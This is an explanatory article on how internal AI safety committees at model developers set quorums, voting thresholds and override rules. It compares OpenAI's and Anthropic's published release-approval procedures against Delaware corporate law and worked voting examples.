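# Quorum, voting and rule-change safeguards for internal AI safety committees

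## What an internal safety committee is and where its authority comes from

An internal AI safety committee is a standing group inside a company that develops AI models. Its members are managers or directors, sometimes joined by an outsider. They assess or decide whether a model is safe enough to train, use inside the company or release. They usually apply the company's safety framework, which is its published policy on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

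Some internal safety committees can stop a release that the chief executive wants, while others can only write a memo about it. An outsider can learn little about a committee's power from its name, and needs to know who created it, how much authority they gave it, which document records that authority, and what procedure the members must follow to use it. The procedure is set by the committee's decision rules, which cover who must take part, how many votes a decision needs, who may act in the committee's place, and who may set its decision aside.

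### Three kinds of body

A management committee is a group that executives appoint, normally from the company's own staff. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has one called the Frontier AI Governance Board, whose members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found no other dedicated risk committee at management level. The paper counted strictly and gave OpenAI no credit, although Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups, points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

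A board committee consists of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs OpenAI and many other American companies, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and it may set up committees of one or more of its members. Such a committee can use the board's powers as far as the board's resolution or the company's bylaws allow. It cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a stockholder vote. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which had four members when Fortune (2025) described it, is a board committee, but it belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, not the board of the company that builds the models.

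An outside body is a separate legal entity that holds rights over the company by contract or through shares. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known case. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) explains that Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a limited liability company, and that company contracts with the people who rule on content on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The power to choose directors extends to every company decision, not just those named in a contract, but it works slowly because someone has to replace a director before anything changes.

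Insiders can get information more easily because they know how the company works and have colleagues to ask. Outsiders depend on public information and what the company chooses to share, but they are freer to take unpopular positions. Schuett and colleagues treat this as the main trade-off between internal and external bodies, and it explains why a developer might put an outsider on an otherwise internal committee.

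### Four degrees of authority

A committee that *advises* gives an opinion, and someone else decides. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, for example, advises the company's leadership on the opportunities and problems that AI raises. A committee that *reviews afterwards* examines decisions others have already made. It can change how the next release goes, but the model under review has already been released.

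A committee with a *veto* can stop a release, but the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. If the committee instead *decides* on releases, the model is held back until the committee votes yes. The two powers lead to much the same result when all members are present and agree. The difference matters when disagreement, illness or lack of time keeps the committee from reaching a decision.

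One committee can hold several degrees of authority at once. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviews the company's safety processes and can also halt a particular release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

Published documents often don't specify how much authority a committee has. Stelling and colleagues gave six developers 75% for their protocols on whether a model may proceed, a high score in their study, but judged that across the frameworks it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Both findings can be true because a document can name the person who decides without mentioning who may overrule that person. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee,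 which leaves unclear whether a release needs either of them. Individual decisions can be just as opaque. When OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions no committee.

### Why an internal committee's decisions seldom bind in law

If a charter gives a management committee the power to decide whether to release a model, and the chief executive releases it against the committee's vote, can anyone enforce that vote?

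Schuett and colleagues call it "very difficult, if not impossible" to make an internal committee's decisions legally binding on the company. They write about "ethics boards", which they define as any collective body intended to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, so their argument covers safety committees too. An external board can bind the company because the two are separate legal entities and can sign a contract, which may include penalties for ignoring the board. An internal committee is part of the company, so there is no second party to enforce such an agreement. Senior management or the board of directors can also disband the committee at any time, and its members, who are employees, have little protection if they push for something unwelcome.

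Even the contract cannot force the company to obey, and the worst legal consequence of disobedience is liability for breach. A developer that expects to earn more from a release than the breach would cost may choose to pay. The contract may also allow the company to override a decision. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a clause that lets the company's directors do so if they reach the same majority as the ethics board did.

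Their conclusion needs some qualification, because they use "internal board" to mean one staffed by employees. A committee of directors is also internal in the everyday sense, but when it acts within its powers, it exercises the board's authority and its decision is the company's decision. Unless the full board takes those powers back, an executive who ignores the committee is ignoring the board. The Delaware Code also allows a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, to give board powers to people who are not directors. In principle, a developer could write its safety committee into the certificate, so that a release without the committee's approval would breach it. Few developers are likely to want this. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose any board with binding powers because it would take power away from the company.

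The remaining source of authority is pressure outside the law. A committee can publish its decision, its members can resign or threaten to, staff can threaten to leave, and shareholders can object. Members who resign in protest give up their seats and leave the company to choose what comes next. In June 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. The resignations effectively ended the board, and later that year Axon announced a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

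### The documents that hold the rules

A committee's charter sets out its powers, members and procedure. (American lawyers also use "charter" for the certificate of incorporation, which is a different document.) The charter has no fixed legal rank of its own. Its force depends on who adopted it and in what form, and decision rules may sit in any of the following documents, from the weakest to the strongest:

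- An internal policy is an instruction that management writes for the company's staff. The charter of a management committee is usually one of these, and outsiders rarely see it.
- A safety framework is a policy too, but a public one, and the law has begun to attach consequences to it. California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.
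- A board resolution is a formal decision of the directors, which they adopt at a meeting or, if all of them agree, by written consent without one. Boards use resolutions to create committees and to fix their powers.
- Bylaws are the company's standing rules for running its affairs. Under the Delaware Code they may deal with the rights and powers of stockholders, directors, officers and employees, as long as they do not conflict with the law or with the certificate of incorporation.
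- The certificate of incorporation is the document that brings the company into existence when its founders file it with the state. It can define and limit the powers of directors, and it can require more directors' votes for an action than the law otherwise demands.

Documents later in the list are generally harder to change. A developer also needs a contract when the committee belongs to another legal entity. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets its authority over the company from a contract and a written consent of the nonprofit's board, neither of which OpenAI has published.

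Whether a rule has any force can depend on which document contains it. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the sole remaining director on a three-seat board had issued himself twenty-five million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The bylaws required a majority of the full board, or two directors, for a valid meeting, so the Delaware Court of Chancery held that he could not validly take those actions. If this rule had appeared only in an internal policy, the company would have had a much weaker case, because the law expressly provides for lawsuits over bylaws and certificates of incorporation, while management can usually waive a policy.

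### The basic terms, and seven people who disagree

The *quorum* is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. The *voting threshold* is the number or share of votes needed for a decision, and it matters whether the share is of all members or only those present. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a ten-member body, where a majority of all members is six, but a majority of those present is four if only seven attend. The *default outcome* is what happens to the model if the committee reaches no decision. *Delegation* means giving the committee's power to a smaller group or one person, such as the chair between meetings. An *override* is a decision by an executive or the board that sets aside the committee's decision or recommendation. If the chief executive can override the committee for any reason, the committee is advisory, even if its charter says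 otherwise.

Suppose a developer has a seven-member committee that must approve the release of every high-risk model. Three members run product or research teams, three come from safety and security, and one is an outsider. Because they are not all directors, this would be a management committee in Delaware. The Delaware Code provides a default quorum and voting rule for board committees whose founding documents don't set their own, but these defaults cover only committees of directors. If this committee's charter omits a quorum or voting rule, no statutory rule fills the gap.

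A new model comes up for approval. The three team heads think it is ready, but the three safety and security members and the outsider think it is not. Nobody changes their mind in what follows.

| Rule in the charter | Who takes part | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum of four; majority of those present | All seven | 3–4 | Blocked |
| Quorum of four; majority of those present | Three team heads, one safety member | 3–1 | Released |
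| Quorum of four; majority of all seven seats | Three team heads, one safety member | 3–1 | Blocked |
| Quorum of five; the model waits if there is no decision | Three team heads, one safety member | No valid vote | Blocked |
| Quorum of five; the release goes ahead if there is no decision in ten days | Three team heads, one safety member | No valid vote | Released |
| The chair, a team head, may approve alone between meetings | The chair | 1–0 | Released |

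Four of the seven members oppose the release in every row, yet the model is released in half of them. This can happen under ordinary rules and with an honest chair. The rule in the first two rows, a quorum of more than half and a majority of those present, is Delaware law's default for committees of directors. On a seven-member committee, it lets three votes carry a decision if enough opponents are absent.

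Rules can also stop a majority from releasing a model. If four members favoured release and three opposed it, a charter that required five votes would block it. Schuett and colleagues warn that a quorum or a majority set too high may leave a board unable to adopt decisions and so bias it "towards inaction". If a committee must approve each release, inaction keeps the model inside the company, but if it only has a veto, the same high threshold makes a release harder to stop.

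## The decision rules AI developers have published

The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic set no quorum or required number of votes for approving a release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision, and at Anthropic, the chief executive and a second officer make it together. OpenAI's directors can reverse a decision, while Anthropic's directors and an independent trust have to agree in one special case. Either company may have attendance and voting rules that it hasn't published.

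### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High capability threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at either threshold, and also while it develops a Critical one.

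Before a deployment, staff run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether more evidence is needed. If the model has crossed one, the group reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work against it and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions.

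The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. That one person makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy and whether to accept the remaining risk. Appendix B sets no conditions on who the designee can be, so the CEO could choose the head of a product team.

OpenAI's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and appoints the chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate. A chief executive who dislikes the group's advice can therefore wait for the terms to end and choose other people. The framework does not specify whether members can lose their seats before then.

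Within the group, the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". Read literally, this makes the chair's opinion the group's opinion whenever the group has to reach one. In the previous section's example of a seven-member committee, three team heads favoured a release and the other four members opposed it. If one of those team heads were the chair, the committee could recommend the release under OpenAI's rule despite the 3–4 split. The rule could also mean that the chair decides only when the members can't agree, and the group may well vote in practice. But the framework sets no voting threshold that would bind the chair, and it specifies neither a quorum nor the number of members.

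A quorum would make little difference to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI writes that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" and that Leadership can make decisions without its participation. Members of an ordinary committee can sometimes stop a decision by staying away, but if this group's members stayed away, the chief executive could go ahead without a recommendation.

This rule has some merit, because a group that could stall a release could also stall an urgent safety measure. OpenAI has a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly, in which the group processes the report urgently while its chair coordinates an immediate response with Leadership. But the no-filibuster rule isn't limited to emergencies or to decisions that improve safety, so it also applies to a routine launch that the group hasn't finished reviewing.

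The Safety Advisory Group does seem to have one power beyond recommending. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes "the final determination". This could matter more than any recommendation, since a model outside the framework needs no Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report or review by the group. But this power seems to conflict with Appendix B, under which Leadership makes *all* final decisions. If the group does decide coverage, the chair can presumably do so alone.

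### What OpenAI's directors can do

The chief executive makes management's final decision, but under Appendix B the board may reverse it or order a different course of action "where necessary". The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from Leadership.

Under OpenAI's framework, the full board can reverse decisions, while the committee observes and asks questions. As the previous section reported, the Delaware Department of Justice describes a committee that can halt a release itself. The two accounts probably differ because OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the recapitalisation that Delaware reviewed. The nonprofit and the company now have separate boards, and the framework doesn't make clear which one may reverse the chief executive's decisions.

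A bigger gap is that Appendix B doesn't require the chief executive to tell the directors about a release before it happens. The board can still order the company to withdraw a model after launch, but by then people have used it. Withdrawal also achieves little if the company has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

There is some evidence that the committee sees release decisions in practice. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether its o1 model was fit for launch and the results of the model's safety evaluations. This review doesn't establish whether the launch needed the committee's agreement. Quartz listed the members that year as Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and the chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon.

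Neither of OpenAI's frameworks gives the committee's quorum or voting threshold. If Delaware's default rules for committees of directors apply, three of the four members must attend, and two votes carry a decision when only three are there. Two directors could then halt a release. If all four attended, a 2–2 split would let the release go ahead. The foundation's board could have set different numbers when it created the committee.

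OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework gives a third set of directors, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversight of "systemic risk" for EU purposes. OpenAI doesn't explain whether oversight includes the power to keep a model off the European market. The document also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but OpenAI doesn't specify who approves it. For more detail on deployment governance, OpenAI refers the reader back to Appendix B.

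Appendix B may soon be replaced. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No new version appears to have come out by mid-November. On November 18, OpenAI described a process that is not in Appendix B. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from internal use to release.

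The November post also says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Appendix B makes the group responsible for reviewing the reports for *each* covered deployment, so "may" could mean that the group's role has been reduced. The word could instead account for decisions during training, which the post also covers and many of which the 2025 framework never sent to the group. An assessor should ask OpenAI whether the group still reviews every covered deployment, because the published wording is consistent with either answer.

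### Anthropic's two officers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties the company's main approval to a Risk Report, published every three to six months, rather than to a particular release. Each report covers all models publicly available on a given date, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks, and why. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 8, 2026, appears to be the latest, though UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch story from early November, reported that Anthropic was considering an update.

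Internal experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The draft and the criticism then go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They must approve the report before sharing it, their decisions and the internal feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors.

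The natural reading of Anthropic's rule is that both people must approve, so either can block a decision. On paper, this is a stronger check than OpenAI's single decider. How much stronger is unclear, because the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two and doesn't specify who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer or who can remove them. An officer whom the chief executive could replace at will would find it hard to refuse approval. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which is considerable power for one member of staff. In a dispute with the chief executive, that power might even include deciding whether both signatures are necessary.

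Because Risk Reports come out only a few times a year, Anthropic can release several models between one report and the next. The policy covers that gap in three ways:

- The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, though Anthropic doesn't define which ones are relevant.
- When the company publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks. The policy names no one who has to approve the analysis.
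- If Anthropic starts using a high-risk model internally between reports, the next Risk Report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

The last of these is review after the fact, which always has limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section on a review process before internal deployment, so at least one layer of procedure is not set out in the policy.

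### When Anthropic's board and trust must agree

In what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, a developer might admit that its model is dangerous but argue that releasing it adds little to the total danger because competitors already offer something similar. Anthropic's approval rule changes if this analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to move forward. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

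It makes sense to ask for more signatures here, because nearly every developer in a race can make this argument by pointing at the others. OpenAI handles the same problem differently. It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, but only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit what OpenAI may do, but Appendix B adds no extra approver, so the chief executive presumably decides whether they are met, as with other decisions.

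One weakness of Anthropic's safeguard is that the policy doesn't say who decides whether the comparison with competitors plays a "major" role. If it plays a smaller role and Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the company must add a written analysis of its competitors and describe its advocacy for regulation, but it doesn't have to involve the board or the trust. In practice, the two officers decide whether the role is major unless someone else objects, and their own decision is final if the board and the trust aren't involved.

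*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), reports that the certificate of incorporation in force that October provided for a board of seven directors. The trust elects four, holders of common shares elect two, and holders of preferred shares elect one. One of the trust's seats was vacant, which left six directors. The chief executive breaks tied votes.

That last rule could decide whether a Risk Report is approved. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, hold the two common-share seats. If they and one other director vote to approve a report that rests on marginal risk, and the remaining three vote against it, the chief executive can break the 3–3 tie in favour of a report he has already approved in his executive role. If someone fills the vacant seat and all seven directors vote without abstaining, approval takes four votes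 and a tie is impossible. These figures may be out of date, since loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before it sold shares to the public.

The trust's approval is a separate requirement, and a tie-breaking vote on the board would not help a chief executive obtain it. The trust is meant to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and loops reports that trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The quorum and voting threshold are probably in the trust agreement, which isn't public. Approving a Risk Report might take three votes, all five, or only two at a meeting of three trustees. Since the trust's approval is the most independent one in Anthropic's procedure, the number of votes it requires is probably the missing figure an assessor should want most.

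Ordinarily, when marginal risk plays no major role, neither body has to approve anything. The trust's remaining power is to elect and remove its own directors, who fill a majority of the board's seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, and those directors would then have to overrule the two officers, by which time the launch could easily be over.

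Two other bodies have no role in the approval steps of version 3.4. One is a safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two can act only if both members attend and agree. The other body is an Executive Risk Council that would oversee security programmes. Anthropic (2026) listed the council among its plans in October 2024. Either body may influence what the company releases, but the policy doesn't require anyone to consult them.

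### Who brings in outside reviewers

The trust has more direct authority over outside scrutiny. Since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, the trust can request an external review of any Risk Report. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers but only has to consult the board. This keeps the two officers from picking a friendly reviewer on their own, although reviews the trust requests may be private.

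A review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted", meaning that outsiders can't judge the company's conclusions from the public version. A report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO, the board or the trust thinks it is. This is the lowest threshold in the policy, and a sensible one, since it makes scrutiny easier to start than to prevent. The other condition is stricter, because a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

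In November 2026 it became unclear whether that condition applied. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had determined it met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But compulsory review depends on whether a *model* crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had said that the company met it without attributing this to any current model. Whether the next heavily redacted report needs an outside reviewer could therefore depend on interpretation, which is the Responsible Scaling Officer's job.

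METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had already examined the same question in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It reviewed part of the August report with access to a private version and other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

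The public takes METR's opinion seriously, but METR has no vote. When the policy requires an external review, the reviewer receives the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days after that. The two officers have usually approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing external review before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

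### Other developers, and the numbers that are public

The most systematic evidence on companies other than these two is the December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, which covered twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and G42. The governance scores in the previous section measure what these companies had written down at the time, so a company would have earned no credit for a strict private procedure.

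A list of members is not enough to show how a committee would settle a disagreement. G42's Frontier AI Governance Board, for example, has four members, so it could split 2–2, and their job titles don't show what would happen to the model after a tie.

OpenAI's two frameworks and Anthropic's policy set no quorum or voting threshold for any body that reviews or approves a model. The closest things to a published voting rule are the final say of OpenAI's advisory group chair, the joint approval of Anthropic's two officers, and the tie-break on Anthropic's board.

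Anthropic is much more precise about votes that concern ownership than about the approval of Risk Reports, where outsiders can't work out how many trustees must agree. According to its prospectus, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. That share also counts in elections for the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

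In the table, "not stated" means the company's safety frameworks don't contain the rule. It may still exist in bylaws, a board resolution or a private charter.

| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Quorum | Voting threshold | Who decides | Who can override | What is unpublished or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leaders; number not stated | The CEO or a designee | Not stated | Not stated; the chair makes any final decisions | The CEO or a designee, on the group's recommendation | The CEO or designee can reject the advice or act without it; the board can reverse the result | Whether the group votes, and whether it still reviews every covered deployment |
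| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Four directors when last described in 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The committee, if it chooses to halt a release | Not stated | The contract and written consent behind its authority |
| Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two | Not stated for the officer | Not stated; both must approve | Both, on the natural reading | The two together, in ordinary cases | No specific override in the policy | What happens if they disagree |
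| Anthropic's board | Seven seats, six filled in October 2026 | The trust elects four, common shareholders two, preferred shareholders one | Not stated | Not stated; the CEO breaks ties | The board and the trust must both approve if marginal risk plays a major role | The trust can withhold its own approval | Who decides that marginal risk plays a major role |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five intended | The trustees | Not stated | Not stated | The trust and the board must both approve in the same case; the trust alone approves external reviewers | The board can withhold its own approval of a report | The trust agreement |

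## Setting the quorum: how many members, and which ones

OpenAI and Anthropic publish no quorum for the bodies that review their models, so anyone designing a safety committee has to borrow rules from company law, medical research and nuclear power. The committee's charter must specify which members to count, how many have to attend, whether certain kinds of member must be present, and what happens when too few attend.

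The size of the quorum determines how few votes can bind everyone. If q members make a quorum and a decision needs a majority of those present, it can pass with as few as floor(q/2) + 1 votes, where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. On a committee with seven seats, a quorum of four therefore lets three members decide, and a quorum of three lets two decide.

According to the legal blog post *The case of the insufficient majority*, California boards follow the same arithmetic, except that creating a committee takes a majority of all seven seats, or four votes.

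Under the formula, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the person abstaining still counts as present. If the charter requires only a majority of the votes *cast*, the minimum can fall further. At a meeting of four where three people abstain, a single vote in favour can pass a motion.

### Which members to count

A charter can define its quorum as a majority of all seats, of the members now serving, or of the members who have no conflict of interest in the decision. If all seven seats on a committee are filled and nobody has a conflict, each definition requires four members. The numbers can differ once members leave or recuse themselves.

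Section 141 of the Delaware Code currently sets different default quorums for boards and their committees. For a board, the default is a majority of the "total number of directors". That phrase refers to all seats, including vacant ones, as Laster (2020) noted in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*. For a committee of directors, the default is a majority of the directors "then serving", so each vacancy can lower the quorum.

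A company can change both numbers, but neither may fall below one third of its base. The company needs a bylaw to lower the board's quorum, and its certificate of incorporation can prohibit such a bylaw. A committee's quorum is easier to lower because a board resolution is enough.

The table shows what happens to a seven-seat committee of directors as members leave and nobody replaces them.

| Members still serving | Quorum if a majority must attend | Fewest votes that can decide | Quorum if one third must attend | Fewest votes that can decide |
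|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If a seven-member committee with a one-third quorum lost four directors, one of the remaining three could decide alone for the committee. If a seven-member board lost four directors, all three remaining directors would have to attend even under the lowest quorum the law allows, and under the default quorum the board couldn't hold a valid meeting.

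A nonstock corporation, the usual form for a Delaware nonprofit, can use its certificate of incorporation to set a quorum below the one-third floor for its governing body and to depart from other parts of section 141. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to a nonprofit's board, so an assessor should ask for the certificate before relying on the floor.

The certificate can also give some directors more votes than others, and under Delaware law the quorum and majority are then counted in votes instead of people. Suppose one director on a board of seven has three votes and the others have one each. Five of the nine votes make a quorum, so that director needs only two colleagues to hold a meeting, and the director's own three votes are a majority of the five present.

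Basing the quorum on all seats, including vacant ones, protects a committee against people who leave seats empty, but it can also paralyse a committee that cannot fill them. Laster recounts the case of Belle Isle, a company whose stockholders enlarged the board from seven seats to ten in 1939 but never filled the new seats. Five years later, four of the seven directors met and issued 75,000 shares. The court held the issue invalid because four was not a majority of ten. In Laster's own case, the director had asked at least six people to join his board, and all of them refused.

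Delaware law avoids this deadlock by letting the remaining directors fill vacancies even when they are too few to do anything else. A safety committee's charter could give its remaining members the same power, and let them keep a model at its current stage until the vacancies are filled. The charter should also set a deadline for filling a seat, perhaps 30 days, after which someone other than the usual appointer chooses. However, a company rushing to meet the deadline may appoint a poor candidate.

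Whether to base the quorum on total seats or serving members also depends on the committee's powers. If a release needs the committee's approval, an executive who leaves seats empty only delays the release. But if the committee can only veto a release, an executive may be able to block the veto by leaving seats empty. For a veto, it is safer to count serving members and set an absolute minimum, such as three people.

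Resignations in protest make it harder to choose between counting serving members and counting seats. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned, leaving two. Those two could have kept issuing opinions in the board's name if the quorum had been a majority of serving members. A quorum based on all eleven seats would have required six members to attend, so the board could not have given the company its approval after the resignations.

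### Members with a conflict of interest

Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest, has much the same effect as a vacancy. Suppose two of the three team heads on the seven-member committee recuse themselves because their bonuses depend on the launch. If the charter sets the quorum at a majority of the five remaining members, three must attend and two votes can decide. If it sets the quorum at a majority of all seven seats but counts only members without a conflict as present, four of the five must attend and three votes are needed. The second rule is better for a high-risk release, though it allows only one more absence.

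Delaware takes a third approach to deals between a company and its own directors. Directors with an interest in the deal may count towards the quorum, but approval by a majority of the disinterested directors is one way to protect the deal from a court challenge. If a safety committee copied only the quorum rule, the two recused team heads could make up half of a quorum of four, leaving two people to vote. A decision that needed a majority of those present would then need three votes and could never pass. If it needed only a majority of those voting, two people would decide for a committee of seven.

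A model release isn't normally a deal between the company and a director, so the charter needs its own definition of a conflict. Delaware's definition of a "material interest" is a good start. It covers a benefit that stockholders in general don't share and that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity. A launch bonus would probably meet that test, while ordinary shares in the company would not.

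Someone also has to decide whether a member has a conflict of interest, and a chair who could decide this alone could remove opponents from the count one at a time. The German Ethics Council, which advises the German parliament and government, guards against this in its *Rules of Procedure* (2025). Members declare their interests at the start of their term, and the council publishes the declarations. If a member and the chair or vice-chairs can't agree on whether there is a conflict, the council decides in that member's absence. On a divided safety committee, though, members could easily vote on the conflict according to whether they support the release.

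### How many must attend

A higher quorum makes it harder for a minority to win, but it also means that fewer absences can stop the committee from acting. The next table shows both effects for a committee with seven filled seats that decides by a majority of those present. The failure rate assumes that each member independently attends nine meetings in ten. The last column uses the earlier example, in which three team heads want a release and the other four members oppose it, and shows the best result the team heads could get depending on which opponents were absent.

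| Quorum | Fewest votes that can decide | Absences that stop a meeting | Meetings that fail | Best result for the team heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.02% | 3–0, released |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.3% | 3–1, released |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.6% | 3–2, released |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 15% | 3–3, blocked |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 52% | 3–4, blocked |

Raising the quorum from four to five doesn't change the minimum number of votes needed to carry a decision, so the team heads can still win with one more opponent present. Only a quorum of six guarantees that no minority of the seven members can carry a decision, but roughly one meeting in seven would then fail to reach quorum, even without deliberate obstruction. Absences would probably block more meetings than the table suggests, because holidays and product launches keep several members away at once.

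This is the practical side of Schuett and colleagues' objection that a high quorum biases a board towards inaction. The objection is serious for a developer that must sometimes act quickly to make a model safer. A committee without a quorum can't approve a patch, withdraw a model or tighten access to it, and executives who often find the committee unavailable will have a good excuse to bypass it.

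Setting different quorums for different decisions can reduce this drawback. The committee might need five members present to approve a release but only three to pause one. Two of those three could then pause a release against the wishes of the other five members, so the pause should expire after a few days unless a full quorum confirms it. Requiring four votes out of all seven seats to approve a release would prevent the team heads from approving it on their own, however many members attend. The next section discusses the drawbacks of that rule.

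Allowing remote attendance is an easier improvement. Delaware law counts directors on a conference call as present if all participants can hear each other. The German Ethics Council generally allows members to join its regular meetings by video but requires at least 14 days' notice, which would be too long for a committee dealing with a newly discovered danger.

### Requiring certain kinds of member

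If a quorum specifies only a number of members, three people from the same product team count the same as three people with different jobs. A composition quorum adds a condition on which members are present. It can require certain members to attend or limit how many members of one kind count toward the total.

American institutional review boards, the ethics boards that review research on human subjects before it begins, have used the first kind for decades. Except in expedited review, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a majority of the members to be present, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and a majority of those present to approve the research. UC San Diego's *Quorum* (2025), a training document for the university's boards, quotes a matching rule from the Food and Drug Administration.

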